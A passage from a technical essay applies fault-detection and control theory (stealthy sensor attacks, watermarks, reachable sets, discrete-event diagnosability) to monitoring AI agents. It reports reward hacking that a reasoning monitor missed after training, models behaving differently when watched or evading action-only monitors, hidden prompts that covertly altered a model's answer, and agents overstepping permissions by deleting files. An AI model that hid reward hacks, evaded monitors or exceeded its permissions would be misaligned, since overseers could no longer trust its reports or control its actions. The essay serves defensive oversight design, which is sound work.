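Suppose x₁ starts at 0 and x₂ at 1, and the deviation is f = −x₂. In the first equation, f cancels x₂, so x₁ stays at 0. In the second, x₂ becomes 0.2x₂ + 0.9x₂ = 1.1x₂, so it grows by 10% each step.

| Step | Deviation f | Reading y = x₁ | Hidden state x₂ |
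|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 2 | −1.21 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 10 | −2.59 | 0 | 2.59 |
| 50 | −117 | 0 | 117 |

Not every blind spot is dangerous. If the second equation had −0.5f in place of −0.9f, x₂ would shrink to 70% of its previous value at each step, and the deviation would die out. *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) gives the general rule that the hidden deviation dies out if the zero's magnitude is below 1 and grows geometrically if it is above 1.

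### The starting condition

The deviation in the table stays hidden only if x₂ is nonzero at the start and the monitor isn't given its value. A monitor given x₂ = 1 would predict a reading of 1 after the first step, but the actual reading would be 0. An observer that started with the correct state would therefore produce a residual of −1, which would then fade much as it would after a wrong initial estimate.

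If the plant starts at rest, the attacker must first move x₂ away from zero, which affects the sensor, but the effect can be tiny. An initial push of f = 0.01 raises the reading to 0.01 for one step. A second push of 0.004 returns the reading to zero and leaves x₂ at −0.0054. From then on, f = −x₂ keeps the reading at zero, and 100 steps later x₂ is about −74. Ordinary sensor noise would hide the 0.01. *Privacy and Security in Network Controlled Systems via Dynamic Masking* (2022) mentions the possibility of driving the plant to the required state before starting the main attack.

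Partial knowledge of the starting state can be enough to expose a deviation. *Dynamic Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems with Side Initial State Information* (Chen, Kar and Moura, 2015) simulates a remotely piloted aircraft whose attacker can tamper with both actuators and two of the three sensors. A detector with no information about the starting state never raised an alarm during the attack. A second detector, which differed only in knowing the initial horizontal velocity, raised one at step 3. Such knowledge need not come from a sensor that an attacker could corrupt, since a vehicle that has not been switched on, for example, has a velocity of zero.

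An attacker who controls both an actuator and the only sensor can subtract the effect of the tampering from each reading before the monitor receives it, so the monitor can't detect the tampering even with complete knowledge of the starting state.

### Where to put another sensor

In the two-variable example, a sensor on x₂ removes the blind spot because it shows the growth directly, whereas a second sensor on x₁ would not help. A sensor on the actuator's output would also remove the blind spot because it would reveal f, much as a position switch would have revealed the stuck valve at Three Mile Island.

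Pasqualetti and colleagues show that sensor placement matters, using a simulated grid with three generators. The monitor has two sensors, which measure the rotor angle and frequency of generator 1. An attacker tampers at two other points in the grid so that the effects cancel before they reach generator 1. The other two generators become unstable while generator 1 runs normally.

The cause is that every path from the two tampered points to the sensors runs through the same variables of generator 1. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that, even when the monitor knows the starting state, an undetectable deviation always exists if there are fewer separate paths to the sensors than tampered points. Having at least as many paths as tampered points rules out such deviations for almost all values of the grid's parameters. Replacing the frequency sensor with one at a different node opens a second path.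 If the monitor doesn't know the starting state, some undetectable deviations remain even after this change, but they die out with time.

### Knowing that something failed, but not what

Suppose two pumps feed a tank through the same pipe:

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + u₁(k) + u₂(k) + f₁(k) + f₂(k)

With the observer used earlier, a shortfall of 0.2 litres a minute in either pump 1 or pump 2 gives the same residuals as the single weak pump did. The monitor can detect the shortfall, but the repair crew won't know which pump to open.

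This can happen even when the two pumps affect the tank unequally. If pump 2 acted on the tank twice as strongly as pump 1, half the shortfall in pump 2 would produce the same residuals. The residuals of two actuators that push the state in the same direction are always proportional, and because the size of the fault is unknown, the size of the residual doesn't show which actuator caused it. A flow meter on either pump would show which one had fallen short.

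Detectability is therefore a property of a single fault, while identifiability depends on which other faults are possible, as the *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) also notes. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an unidentifiable set of k components exists if and only if an undetectable set of at most 2k components exists. If two deviations have the same effect on the readings, combining one with the reverse of the other leaves the readings unchanged. In the tank, for example, an excess of 0.2 from pump 1 and a shortfall of 0.2 from pump 2 cancel out in the readings.

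Checking a large plant for this takes a lot of computation, because it means examining every set of 2k components. A plant with 100 state variables and sensors in total requires about 3.9 million checks just to cover faults in two components.

*Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (Taheri, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a corresponding condition for nonlinear systems. Each fault has a signature, the direction in which it moves the readings and their rates of change. A monitor can isolate a fault only if no combination of the other faults' signatures reproduces its signature. In a nonlinear system, signatures change with the system's state, so a fault that can be isolated at one moment may not be at another.

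### Test signals and the worst case

An active monitor adds a test signal to the commands and checks that the plant responds as it should. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that this adds no power against an omniscient attacker, who knows the equations and the full state at all times. Because the plant is linear, the test signal changes its output by the same amount with or without the deviation f. Both sides of y(a, f) = y(b, 0) therefore stay equal, and the attacker can design f without knowing what the monitor will inject.

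In the two-variable example, the fixed sequence f(k) = −1.1ᵏ stays hidden whatever the operators command. The rule f = −x₂ gives the same sequence while the plant is undisturbed, but is easier to detect. Suppose the operators raise the command by 1, and it acts through the same actuator as f. A healthy plant that started at rest would give readings of 1 after one step and 0.6 after two. Under the rule, the readings are 1 and then 1.5, because the command changes x₂, which changes f. *Privacy and Security in Network Controlled Systems via Dynamic Masking* similarly warns that changing the reference during an attack can expose it.

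Test signals still help against weaker attackers and ordinary wear. A hidden test signal, which engineers call a watermark, exposes an attacker who replays old sensor recordings, because the recordings lack the response to the new signal. Test signals can also show which of the two pumps is faulty if the faulty one delivers a fixed fraction of its command, because its fault, like an idle thruster's, disappears from the residual while its command is zero.

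The results depend on assumptions that real plants meet only approximately:

| Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The plant is linear | Effects no longer simply add, so the proofs don't apply |
| The monitor knows the equations | It has to tolerate its own prediction errors, and more deviations fit inside that tolerance |
| The attacker knows the equations and the full state | The cancellation is imperfect and the readings change |
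| There is no noise | Undetectable deviations remain, and others can also hide in the noise |

An attacker with only rough knowledge of the plant may still evade the monitor. *Online Detection and Mitigation of Robust Zero Dynamics Anomaly Behavior* (2025) describes such attacks, which disturb the readings by an amount the attacker can make very small. The paper also proposes a way to detect them in nonlinear plants.

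### Can a model's text reveal its state?

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) studies the same kind of question for a language model, treated as a dynamical system. The model's state x(t) is the context window, the last C tokens of text. The network computes y(t) = φ(x(t)), which includes a score for each possible next token, and a rule π chooses the next token, u(t) = π(y(t)). The window then drops its oldest token and adds the new one.

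If φ and π are deterministic, an outsider who sees the output can reconstruct the last t tokens of the state after t steps, and the whole state after C steps. This is because each output token enters the window, so after C steps the window contains only output tokens. Someone who also knows the initial prompt can reconstruct the whole state from the start.

The theorem requires that the model feed only tokens back to itself. If it feeds back vectors of arbitrary numbers, Liu and colleagues show that one can build a model whose output stays the same while its state varies, so the output reveals nothing about the state. Many other models that use vectors could still be readable.

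The result also fails if part of the input is hidden. Providers often give a model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may not see. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B with 100 different hidden prompts of one token each, with the models always choosing the highest-scoring next token. Over up to 100 tokens of output, the largest group of hidden prompts that led to identical text contained 35% of the prompts for GPT-2 and 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. When the hidden prompt was a vector made by averaging ten random tokens, the figures were 70% and 15%.

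A user prompt optimised to make GPT-2 respond differently to each of 1,000 hidden one-token prompts shrank the largest group of hidden prompts that remained indistinguishable to 1%, or about ten. The test signal helped in this setting because nobody had designed the hidden prompts to resist it.

In another test, hidden vectors kept LLaMA-2-7B's answer identical to the normal one at first, then changed it. When asked whether language models are dangerous, the model gave its usual first sentence and then added a link to an outside site. Finding such a vector took less than ten minutes on old graphics cards. A monitor that had read only the first sentence could not have detected the change. The models date from 2019 and 2023 and the hidden prompts were unrealistically short, so the percentages are a poor guide to present systems.

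### Activations as an extra sensor

Choosing a token discards most of what the network computes. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations (the numbers inside the network) at the last token. The theorem covers standard transformers with smooth components, random initial weights and a finite number of ordinary training steps. Exceptions exist, for example if two tokens have exactly the same internal representation, but random initialisation and training have zero probability of producing them. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts had matching activations.

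Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the activations at every position in one layer. It works through the prompt in order, trying candidates for each token until the activations match. Recovering the prompt from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also starts from the activations at every position, using GPT-2's last layer. It notes that since the theorem guarantees a single correct answer, the remaining difficulty is computing it efficiently.

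Activations might not be necessary. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof could extend to the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. If so, two hidden prompts that produce the same words would still produce different probabilities. The proof ignores the rounding that real computers do, but the appendix also cites experiments in which researchers often recovered input text from the probabilities.

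A saved record of an agent's activations or probabilities could in principle reveal that the model received text missing from the log. The record would identify that text but would not show how the model interpreted it.

### From plants to agents

The condition y(a, f) = y(b, 0) has a counterpart for agents. If two runs leave identical records, a monitor that has only those records must treat them alike. This follows from logic alone, without linear equations, so it holds for any agent. The description of undetectable deviations as zero dynamics, the rule about 2k components and the result on test signals all depend on linearity, so for agents they are only analogies.

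An unlogged channel is like a missing sensor. Suppose a coding agent's log covers file edits but not network traffic. The log will then be the same whether or not the agent sends a configuration file to an outside server. In one respect this is worse than the plant's case, where the hidden x₂ constantly affects the measured x₁, so f has to cancel that effect at every step, which a worn part would do only by a remarkable coincidence. An unlogged network call may not affect the logged files, so it can stay hidden without any cancellation, whether it was an honest mistake or sabotage.

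Software also has an advantage over physical systems because its whole state can often be read. A snapshot can include every file in a test environment, whereas engineers can't measure every part of a power grid. The snapshots that Qu and colleagues take before each run also provide the starting condition, as the known initial velocity does for the aircraft. How much a deployed agent's logs cover is a separate, practical question.

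Attribution is harder than detection. In the example of the two servers, the log entry for the unwanted edit is the same whether the model misread the instruction, obeyed a sentence planted in a file, or pursued a goal of its own, just as the tank's residual was the same for either pump. The repair depends on the cause, since rewording the instruction could correct a misreading but wouldn't stop planted text or change the model's goals.

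A complete record of the agent's inputs helps an investigator test whether planted text caused an unwanted edit. The investigator can delete the suspicious sentence, rerun the task several times and see whether the edit becomes rarer. It is harder to tell a misreading from a goal of the model's own, because there may be no sentence to delete.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about models that can pick up clues that they are being tested. Suppose two possible goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation the tests cover, but to different behaviour elsewhere. Then the test results have the same probabilities under both goals, and no analysis of them can show which goal the model has. The theorem assumes that two such goals exist. To show that this can happen in practice, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply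 when its prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour changed when the prompt conveyed the same thing only implicitly.

The paper also gives a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If the context gives the model I nats of information about whether it is being tested, the probability of any action can differ by at most √(2I). With 0.02 nats, the difference is at most 20 percentage points, and with no information, the behaviour must be the same. Making tests hard to distinguish from real work therefore makes their results more informative.

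Santos-Grueiro concludes that closing the remaining gap would require evidence beyond the model's inputs and outputs. Activations are an obvious candidate, but Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that they determine the prompt. Santos-Grueiro considers how to tell whether a particular internal feature reflects a lasting goal or a superficial rule that happens to work in the tests an open problem.

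## Random faults and deliberate deviation

A pump bearing wears out at the same rate whether or not a monitor is running, so an engineer can guarantee how well a monitor will detect the wear. In the tank with the noisy gauge, the chi-squared test with a 1% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm every 100 minutes on average and takes about 4 minutes to detect the weak pump. Both figures will hold next year if the model of the tank is still right, because the fault doesn't depend on the alarm threshold.

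Someone who tampers with the tank on purpose can learn the alarm threshold and stay below it. The average detection time then means little, because the alarm may never sound. The operators can still calculate how far the water could move from its proper level without triggering the alarm, and decide whether that is acceptable. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) compares this to designing a building for a thousand-year earthquake. If the plant can withstand the strongest attacker, it can also withstand weaker ones.

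### Stealthy and hidden attacks

A stealthy attack, which Hashemi and colleagues call a "zero-alarm attack", keeps the residual below the alarm threshold at every step. It need not be strictly undetectable, which would require the readings to match those of some healthy plant exactly. The residual can stay well away from zero for hours without crossing the threshold.

A complete absence of alarms can reveal such an attack. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a healthy tank has only about a 5% chance of going five hours without an alarm, so an operator who expects a few false alarms per shift might notice that they have stopped. A hidden attack lacks this sign because alarms continue at their normal rate.

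*On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) assumes an attacker who knows the plant's equations, the observer and the alarm test, and who can read and overwrite every sensor at every step. Hashemi and colleagues assume the same. Few real attackers have this much knowledge and access, so the results are upper limits on what tampering with sensors can achieve.

### A bound on the damage

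Suppose the attacker controls the tank's gauge. The observer still corrects its estimate by 0.4 times the residual, but the attacker now decides what the residual is. Leaving out noise, the estimation error (the real level minus the estimated one) follows

e(k+1) = 0.9e(k) − 0.4r(k)

The factor was 0.5 when the gauge was accurate. It is now 0.9 because the corrections no longer carry any information about the real water level, so only the drain shrinks the error.

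To avoid an alarm, the residual must stay within 0.2 × √6.63 = 0.515 litres of zero. The attack can therefore add at most 0.4 × 0.515 = 0.206 litres to the error each minute, while a tenth of the existing error disappears. These two effects balance at 2.06 litres, and no stealthy attack can push the error further. For any plant with one state variable that the sensor measures directly, the bound is

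|e| ≤ L√(αΣ) / (1 − A)

where α is the alarm threshold and Σ is the residual's normal variance.

The operators care more about the amount of water in the tank than about the estimate. Suppose the controller uses the estimate to send the pump the command 1 + 0.5(10 − x̂). Each minute, the water's deviation from 10 litres becomes 0.4 of its previous value plus half the estimation error, so it can reach 0.5 × 2.06 / 0.6 = 1.72 litres. In the worst case, the tank holds 11.72 litres while the gauge shows 9.14. If the rim is at 13 litres, a stealthy attack on the gauge can make the tank overflow only if noise adds another 1.3 litres.

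A lower threshold tightens the bound but causes more false alarms. The table applies four thresholds from Murguia and Ruths to the tank:

| False-alarm rate per minute | Threshold α | Largest error in the estimate (litres) | Largest deviation of the water (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.63 | 2.06 | 1.72 |
| 5% | 3.84 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 2.70 | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| 20% | 1.64 | 1.02 | 0.85 |

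Going from 1% to 20% halves the bound, but operators who get a false alarm every five minutes will probably start ignoring the alarms.

Another option is to make the gain L smaller, because false readings enter the estimate through it. At L = 0 the attack has no effect, but the estimate then doesn't depend on the sensors, so the observer is of little use. Murguia and Ruths therefore shrink the bound while keeping the effect of noise on the residual within a fixed limit. In their example, which has two state variables, this reduced the larger of the two gains from 1.16 to about 0.13.

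The bound also depends on the drain. Without it, A would be 1, the errors would never fade, and a stealthy attack could eventually move the estimate any distance. Both papers therefore restrict their results to plants that settle without control.

With several state variables, the bound becomes a region called the reachable set, which contains every state the attack could produce. Its exact shape is usually too hard to compute, so engineers look for the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. Hashemi and colleagues tried two ways of finding one, and both ellipsoids fitted the states from simulated stealthy attacks fairly tightly.

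Engineers can also use the reachable set to choose a controller. In *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025) start from an existing controller and construct a family of others that behave identically when there are no disturbances or attacks. They then pick the one with the smallest reachable set, which protects the plant without reducing its normal performance. They measure the set by its volume, which is only a rough guide to harm, because two sets can have the same volume even if one extends towards states where a tank overflows and the other towards states where its level is slightly low.

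### When alarms continue at the normal rate

A hidden attack on the tank stays within the bound only during the 99% of minutes without an alarm. The alarm sounds in the other 1% anyway, so if operators only count alarms, the residual can be any size in those minutes. Hashemi and colleagues simulated this with a 5% false-alarm rate. The reachable set grew noticeably when the test statistic in the alarm steps was 10 or 100 times the threshold, but not when it was at most twice the threshold.

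Murguia and Ruths propose additional tests that check whether the residual's average and variance are normal. In a healthy plant with one sensor, the statistic J = (r/σ)² averages 1. If the extra tests keep J at that average, it can exceed 100 in at most one minute out of a hundred. For the tank, J exceeds 100 when the residual is beyond 2 litres. The residual is therefore bounded with a chosen probability instead of always. Having an operator check the residual's size whenever an alarm sounds would add a further safeguard, because ordinary noise almost never produces a residual of 2 litres.

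### Replay, covert attacks and secret signals

Weaker attackers know less, and which defences work depends on what they lack. In a replay attack, the attacker feeds the monitor old sensor recordings in place of current readings. The attacker needs recordings from a period when the plant was running steadily and a way to substitute them, but doesn't need to know the plant's equations. In a covert attack, the attacker tampers with actuators and sensors together so that the readings look normal, which requires an accurate model of the plant. Ding and colleagues point out that an attacker can get such a model by eavesdropping on commands and readings for long enough, so one of their two detection schemes encrypts the signals.

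In 2009, Mo and Sinopoli proposed the hidden test signal, or watermark, as a defence against replay attacks. The controller adds small random amounts to its commands, and only the monitor knows them.

In the tank, suppose the secret random additions have a standard deviation of 0.2 litres a minute. The observer predicts the effect of the full command, including the addition, so the residual in normal operation is the same as before. During a replay, the mismatch between old and new additions adds a variance of 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 to the usual 0.04. The alarm rate rises from 1% to about 14% a minute, or roughly one alarm every 7 minutes. Without the additions, it would have stayed at 1% during the replay.

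The signal also disturbs the healthy tank, where the water level varies by an extra 0.22 litres (one standard deviation). Halving the signal halves this variation, but a replay then raises the alarm rate to only about 3.5%.

An attacker who knows both the test signal and the plant's equations can work out the response that the monitor expects. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that test signals don't help detect this omniscient attacker. A test signal also doesn't reveal a covert attack that uses a perfect model of the plant, even if the attacker has no access to the signal, because the readings still contain the plant's real response to it. To counter covert attacks, defenders have to make the attacker's model wrong. Ding and colleagues mention the "moving target" method, in which the defender keeps changing part of the system's dynamics.

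### Where AI agents fit

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, divides what a monitor should detect by what the AI system does, listing mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and the pursuit of an unsanctioned strategy. Deciding what a monitor can guarantee also requires knowing whether the deviation would change if the monitor changed.

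| Source of deviation | When someone reruns the task | Depends on the monitor? | What a developer can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Appears now and then | No | A false-alarm rate and a detection rate |
| Systematic misreading | Appears nearly every time | No | Both rates, for the kinds of instruction tested |
| Shortcut learned in training | Appears wherever the shortcut works | Only if training used the monitor's signal | Both rates, if the monitor played no part in training |
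| Conduct that depends on being watched | May appear only outside tests | Yes | A limit on the harm possible without an alarm |

A language model normally picks each token at random from a set of probabilities, which causes sampling error. Suppose a coding agent is told to change only the test server's file, but in 3 runs out of 100 it also changes the production server's. Taking a majority vote over three independent runs would reduce the error rate to about 0.3%. But if the agent misreads the instruction and makes the extra change in 97 runs out of 100, the same vote raises the error rate to 99.7%. Statisticians call the random part of an error variance and the systematic part bias, and repetition reduces only the variance.

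Rerunning a task many times from the same starting point shows whether a deviation is random or systematic, but not whether a systematic deviation comes from a misreading, a learned shortcut or a goal of the model's own.

Standard engineering guarantees still work reasonably well when an agent misreads an instruction. Installing a monitor doesn't change the ambiguity in a sentence, so a detection rate measured on a hundred ambiguous instructions should hold for the next hundred of the same kind. It may not hold for untested kinds, which are less of a concern with a machine such as a pump because it can fail in only a limited number of ways.

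### Training against the monitor

A model trained on coding problems may learn to make the tests pass without fixing the bug, because passing the tests earned the reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. Like a misreading, this habit does not respond to the monitor during a run, but training can make it do so.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the reasoning the model writes before answering. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning,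 mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that searched the reasoning for words about hacking would have shown a large improvement even though the model was hacking more.

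This could have happened without the model intending to conceal anything. Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut earned less reward, so training made that reasoning rarer but left the shortcuts in place. Training had the same effect as an attacker who knows the threshold, because it changed the behaviour until the monitor detected less. One small run is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a production model, but the comparison run makes the cause fairly clear.

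The same problem can arise without an explicit penalty. A developer who retrains a model whenever the monitor raises too many alarms, and releases the first version that doesn't, is selecting for the ability to avoid alarms as well as for good behaviour. The detection rate measured beforehand no longer applies to the released model. A second monitor that played no part in training or selection would give a more accurate figure. Engineers don't usually have this problem with pumps, because they don't select pumps for their ability to keep a residual small.

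### Conduct that depends on being watched

According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), UK AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when a monitor is present. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models get past action-only monitors more often than earlier models did. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. A detection rate measured on an older model may therefore be too optimistic for a newer one, even if nobody trained the newer model against the monitor.

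Random checks resemble the secret signal in the tank, because an agent can't behave well only in inspected runs if it can't tell which runs those are. Santos-Grueiro's limit shows how strict this condition is. If an unwanted edit appears in 1% of test runs, guaranteeing a rate of at most 2% in real runs requires that the context reveal no more than 0.00005 nats of information about whether the model is in a test.

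The reachable-set formula can't bound the harm an agent does, because it assumes that old errors fade. An unwanted edit stays in the file until someone reverses it, so small deviations accumulate, and a single deletion can do all the damage at once. Permissions give a firmer limit. If the coding agent's credentials don't work on the production server, it can't use them to change that server's configuration file, regardless of its motives or what the monitor misses. When a task requires access to both servers, the possible damage depends on how much the agent can change before someone checks the log and how much of that they can undo.

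## Fault detection for sequences of discrete actions

State equations suit quantities that vary continuously, such as a water level. A coding agent's run is a sequence of separate events, such as reading a file, editing it, running the tests and pushing the result to a shared repository. A file either exists or it doesn't, with no values in between. Engineers model systems like this, including traffic lights and production lines, as discrete-event systems. The models specify which events can follow which, which can be prevented, and which appear in the log.

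### Permitted, forbidden and unseen events

An automaton models the plant with a finite set of states, a finite set of events, and a rule that gives the next state after each event. Suppose a user tells a coding agent to fix bugs one at a time and to delete nothing. The events are read, edit, test, delete and push. One file contains one of the project's 42 tests. The computer can carry out a read, edit, test or push at any time, but it can delete that file only once. A push after the deletion also removes the file from the shared repository.

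A supervisor restricts the plant by enabling some events and disabling others, depending on what has happened so far. Here is one that matches the user's instruction:

| Last permitted event | Events enabled next |
|---|---|
| None yet, or push | read |
| read | edit |
| edit | test |
| test | edit, push |

It never enables delete.

Some events are uncontrollable, meaning no supervisor can prevent them. Gu and Zhu (2026) apply this theory to language models in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*. They treat an agent's tool calls as controllable, because the harness can block them, and tool results, human decisions and outside incidents as uncontrollable.

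Events can also be unobservable. The projection P erases these from a run and leaves the log. If the log omits deletions, then

P(read, edit, delete, test, push) = read, edit, test, push

which is also the log of a faultless run. The supervisor has only the projected sequence, so it must treat the two runs alike. This is the discrete version of the condition y(a, f) = y(b, 0) for undetectable deviations in a plant.

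### Diagnosability

Sampath and colleagues gave the standard definition of a diagnosable fault in 1995, and *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) restates it. A fault is diagnosable if there is a number n such that, once n more events have followed the fault, no fault-free run could have produced the same log. The same n must work for every run that contains the fault. The count includes events missing from the log, as *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (2010) points out. Sampath and colleagues also assume that the plant cannot loop forever through unobservable events, since the log would then stop growing.

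If the log records deletions, the agent's deletion is diagnosable with n = 0, because the supervisor never permits one. Papers on the subject usually omit this case. For example, *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) assumes that all faults are unobservable, since an observable one "can be trivially diagnosed".

If the log omits deletions, it will still match the log of a faultless run even after the agent fixes a hundred more bugs. No n is large enough, so the deletion is not diagnosable.

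Now suppose the log omits deletions but records how many tests ran, and that nothing else changes this number. The next test after the deletion shows 41 instead of 42. The wait is longest when the agent deletes the file just after a test and then pushes, because it must read and edit before it tests again. The deletion is therefore diagnosable with n = 4.

This bound disappears if the supervisor lets the agent make any number of edits before testing. The next test would still reveal the deletion, but there would be no limit on how many events could come first. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, calls this eventual diagnosability and distinguishes it from the bounded diagnosability that Sampath's definition requires.

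Checking diagnosability takes polynomial time for a single automaton. For several interacting automata, such as a team of agents, the problem is PSPACE-complete, according to *Complexity of Detectability, Opacity and A-Diagnosability for Modular Discrete Event Systems* (2017). The work can therefore grow exponentially with the number of agents.

### When a disabled event happens anyway

*Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems* (Carvalho, Wu and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who has taken over some of a plant's actuators. In an actuator enablement attack, the attacker re-enables an event that the supervisor has disabled, so the event can happen.

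This is the closest formal counterpart to an agent that does more than its user allowed. The user's instruction disables delete, but it has no effect on the delete tool if the harness runs whatever the model requests. Gu and Zhu likewise describe rules in a system prompt as "only a request to the LLM". The deletion can happen without an attacker, because the mathematics requires only that a disabled event can occur.

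Carvalho and colleagues also describe the reverse, an actuator disablement attack, which resembles an agent doing less than its user asked. The attack cannot take the plant to an unsafe state that the supervisor would have avoided, but it can keep the task from finishing.

Their construction for enablement attacks has three steps:

1. For every event the attacker can force, add a second copy to the plant with the same effect. In the agent's case, this adds a forced delete beside the ordinary one.
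2. Wherever the supervisor disables the ordinary event, let the forced copy happen without changing the supervisor's state. (Uncontrollable events get the same treatment, since an attack can make them possible at unexpected moments.)
3. Run the two modified automata together.

The result contains every run that the attack makes possible. For the agent, these are the permitted runs with at most one deletion inserted, at any point. Finding the attack is then an ordinary diagnosis problem in which the forced delete is the fault. The detector uses the log to track every state the plant could be in and marks whether each possibility includes an attack. When all of them do, an attack is certain, and the supervisor permanently disables every controllable event.

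A detector can become certain of an attack too late for the supervisor to keep the plant out of an unsafe state, so Carvalho and colleagues define a stricter condition called safe controllability. For every attack and every continuation that leads to an unsafe state, the detector must identify the attack with certainty before the plant reaches that state, and there must be at least one controllable event in between that the supervisor can block. They state that, under their model of attack and defence, the plant stays out of its unsafe states if and only if this condition holds.

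In their example, the supervisor disables event b in state 2. The attacker forces b, which takes the plant to state 3, and the detector flags this immediately. But from state 3 the uncontrollable event c leads to state 4, which is unsafe, so the condition fails.

For the agent, the outcome depends on what counts as unsafe. The table compares losing the file with pushing a version that lacks it, assuming that the harness can refuse a push but not a deletion:

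| What the log records | Diagnosable? | Can the supervisor prevent the bad push? | Can it prevent the loss of the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every deletion | Yes, at once | Yes | No |
| The number of tests, but no deletions | Yes, within 4 events | Not always | No |
| Neither | No | No | No |

With the test count alone, the agent can delete the file after its last test and push immediately, in which case the harness detects the deletion three events after the push.

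Better logging does not change the last column. If nobody has another copy of the file, the plant is in an unsafe state as soon as the deletion happens, and there is no later event to block. The user can then learn from the log what was lost. A backup would change the answer because the deletion could be undone.

*Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) calls a fault prognosable if observations made before it occurs show that it is certain to occur. The agent's deletion can follow any event but need not follow any of them, so a monitor cannot predict it with certainty from any log.

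The analysis assumes a worst-case attacker that forces an event at every opportunity. Carvalho and colleagues prove that a plant that is safe against this attacker is also safe against less persistent ones. The guarantee therefore holds however often an agent oversteps, and whether or not it behaves differently when watched, provided that the model includes everything the agent can do.

*On Decidability of Existence of Fortified Supervisors Against Covert Actuator Attackers* (Tai, Lin and Su, 2023) is about attackers who interfere only when this will not expose them. The goal is to replace the supervisor with one that permits the same normal behaviour but gives these attackers no way to cause damage. Tai, Lin and Su prove that a finite procedure can always determine whether such a replacement exists, even though there may be infinitely many candidates and infinitely many attackers.

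### Refusing the call

To protect a file that has no backup, the harness has to refuse the delete call before it runs. Gu and Zhu design a harness that does this by keeping a model of what has happened so far and checking each proposed call against it. Each deployment uses up one human approval, so the agent can't deploy twice on the same one.

Their main example is an agent that releases software, where an incident may freeze all releases at any moment. If a rollout finishes by itself once started, they find that no safe supervisor can permit any deployment, because an incident might start mid-rollout. Adding a separate publish step that the harness can block solves this. As with safe controllability, there must still be something left to block after the trouble starts.

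They also simulated the harness with a scripted agent that sometimes tried to deploy without approval. The harness allowed no unauthorised deployments. In runs with no malicious instructions, a classifier that looked only for such instructions let the agent deploy too early about 15% of the time, because the script sometimes took steps out of order. The harness also refused about 1.5 harmless but premature requests per run. The script always carries on after a refusal, whereas a real model might give up or look for a way around it.

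The guarantee depends on four assumptions: the model starts in the right state, it continues to match the real system, the states it labels safe are safe, and nothing bypasses the harness. Gu and Zhu consider the translation from calls to events the part most prone to error. For example, the harness could translate a call that deletes the production database into the event for deleting the staging copy. A permitted call can also do harm through its contents, as when an approved edit adds a security hole.

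### Counting extra and missing steps

Companies and hospitals have a related problem, because the steps they take to process an invoice or treat a patient often differ from the official procedure. Conformance checking compares a log of the actual steps with that procedure. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading method, alignment, which searches for the permitted sequence closest to the log. An unmatched step in the log is a log move (an extra step), and an unmatched step in the permitted sequence is a model move (a missing step).

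Suppose the agent's log is read, edit, delete, push. The closest permitted run is read, edit, test, push:

| Log | read | edit | delete | – | push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted run | read | edit | – | test | push |

If each extra or missing step has a cost of 1, this alignment has a total cost of 2. No alignment has a lower cost, because the delete cannot be matched to another step and the supervisor does not permit a push without a test. Rehse and colleagues define fitness as 1 minus the cost divided by the worst possible cost. If nothing had matched, there would have been four extra and four missing steps, so the worst possible cost is 8 and the fitness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

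The alignment is a discrete counterpart of the residual, but easier to interpret than a number of litres because it shows which steps went wrong. The fitness score is less useful as an alarm, because a log of 201 events whose only fault is a single deletion still has a fitness of 1 − 1/401, or 0.998. A monitor for agents should check the individual moves, or weight a deletion much more heavily than an extra read.

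Alignment also can't show that an action was executed if the log omits it. If the log had omitted the deletion, the cost would be 1, for the missing test, and the alignment would not show that the file had been deleted.

### AgentLTL

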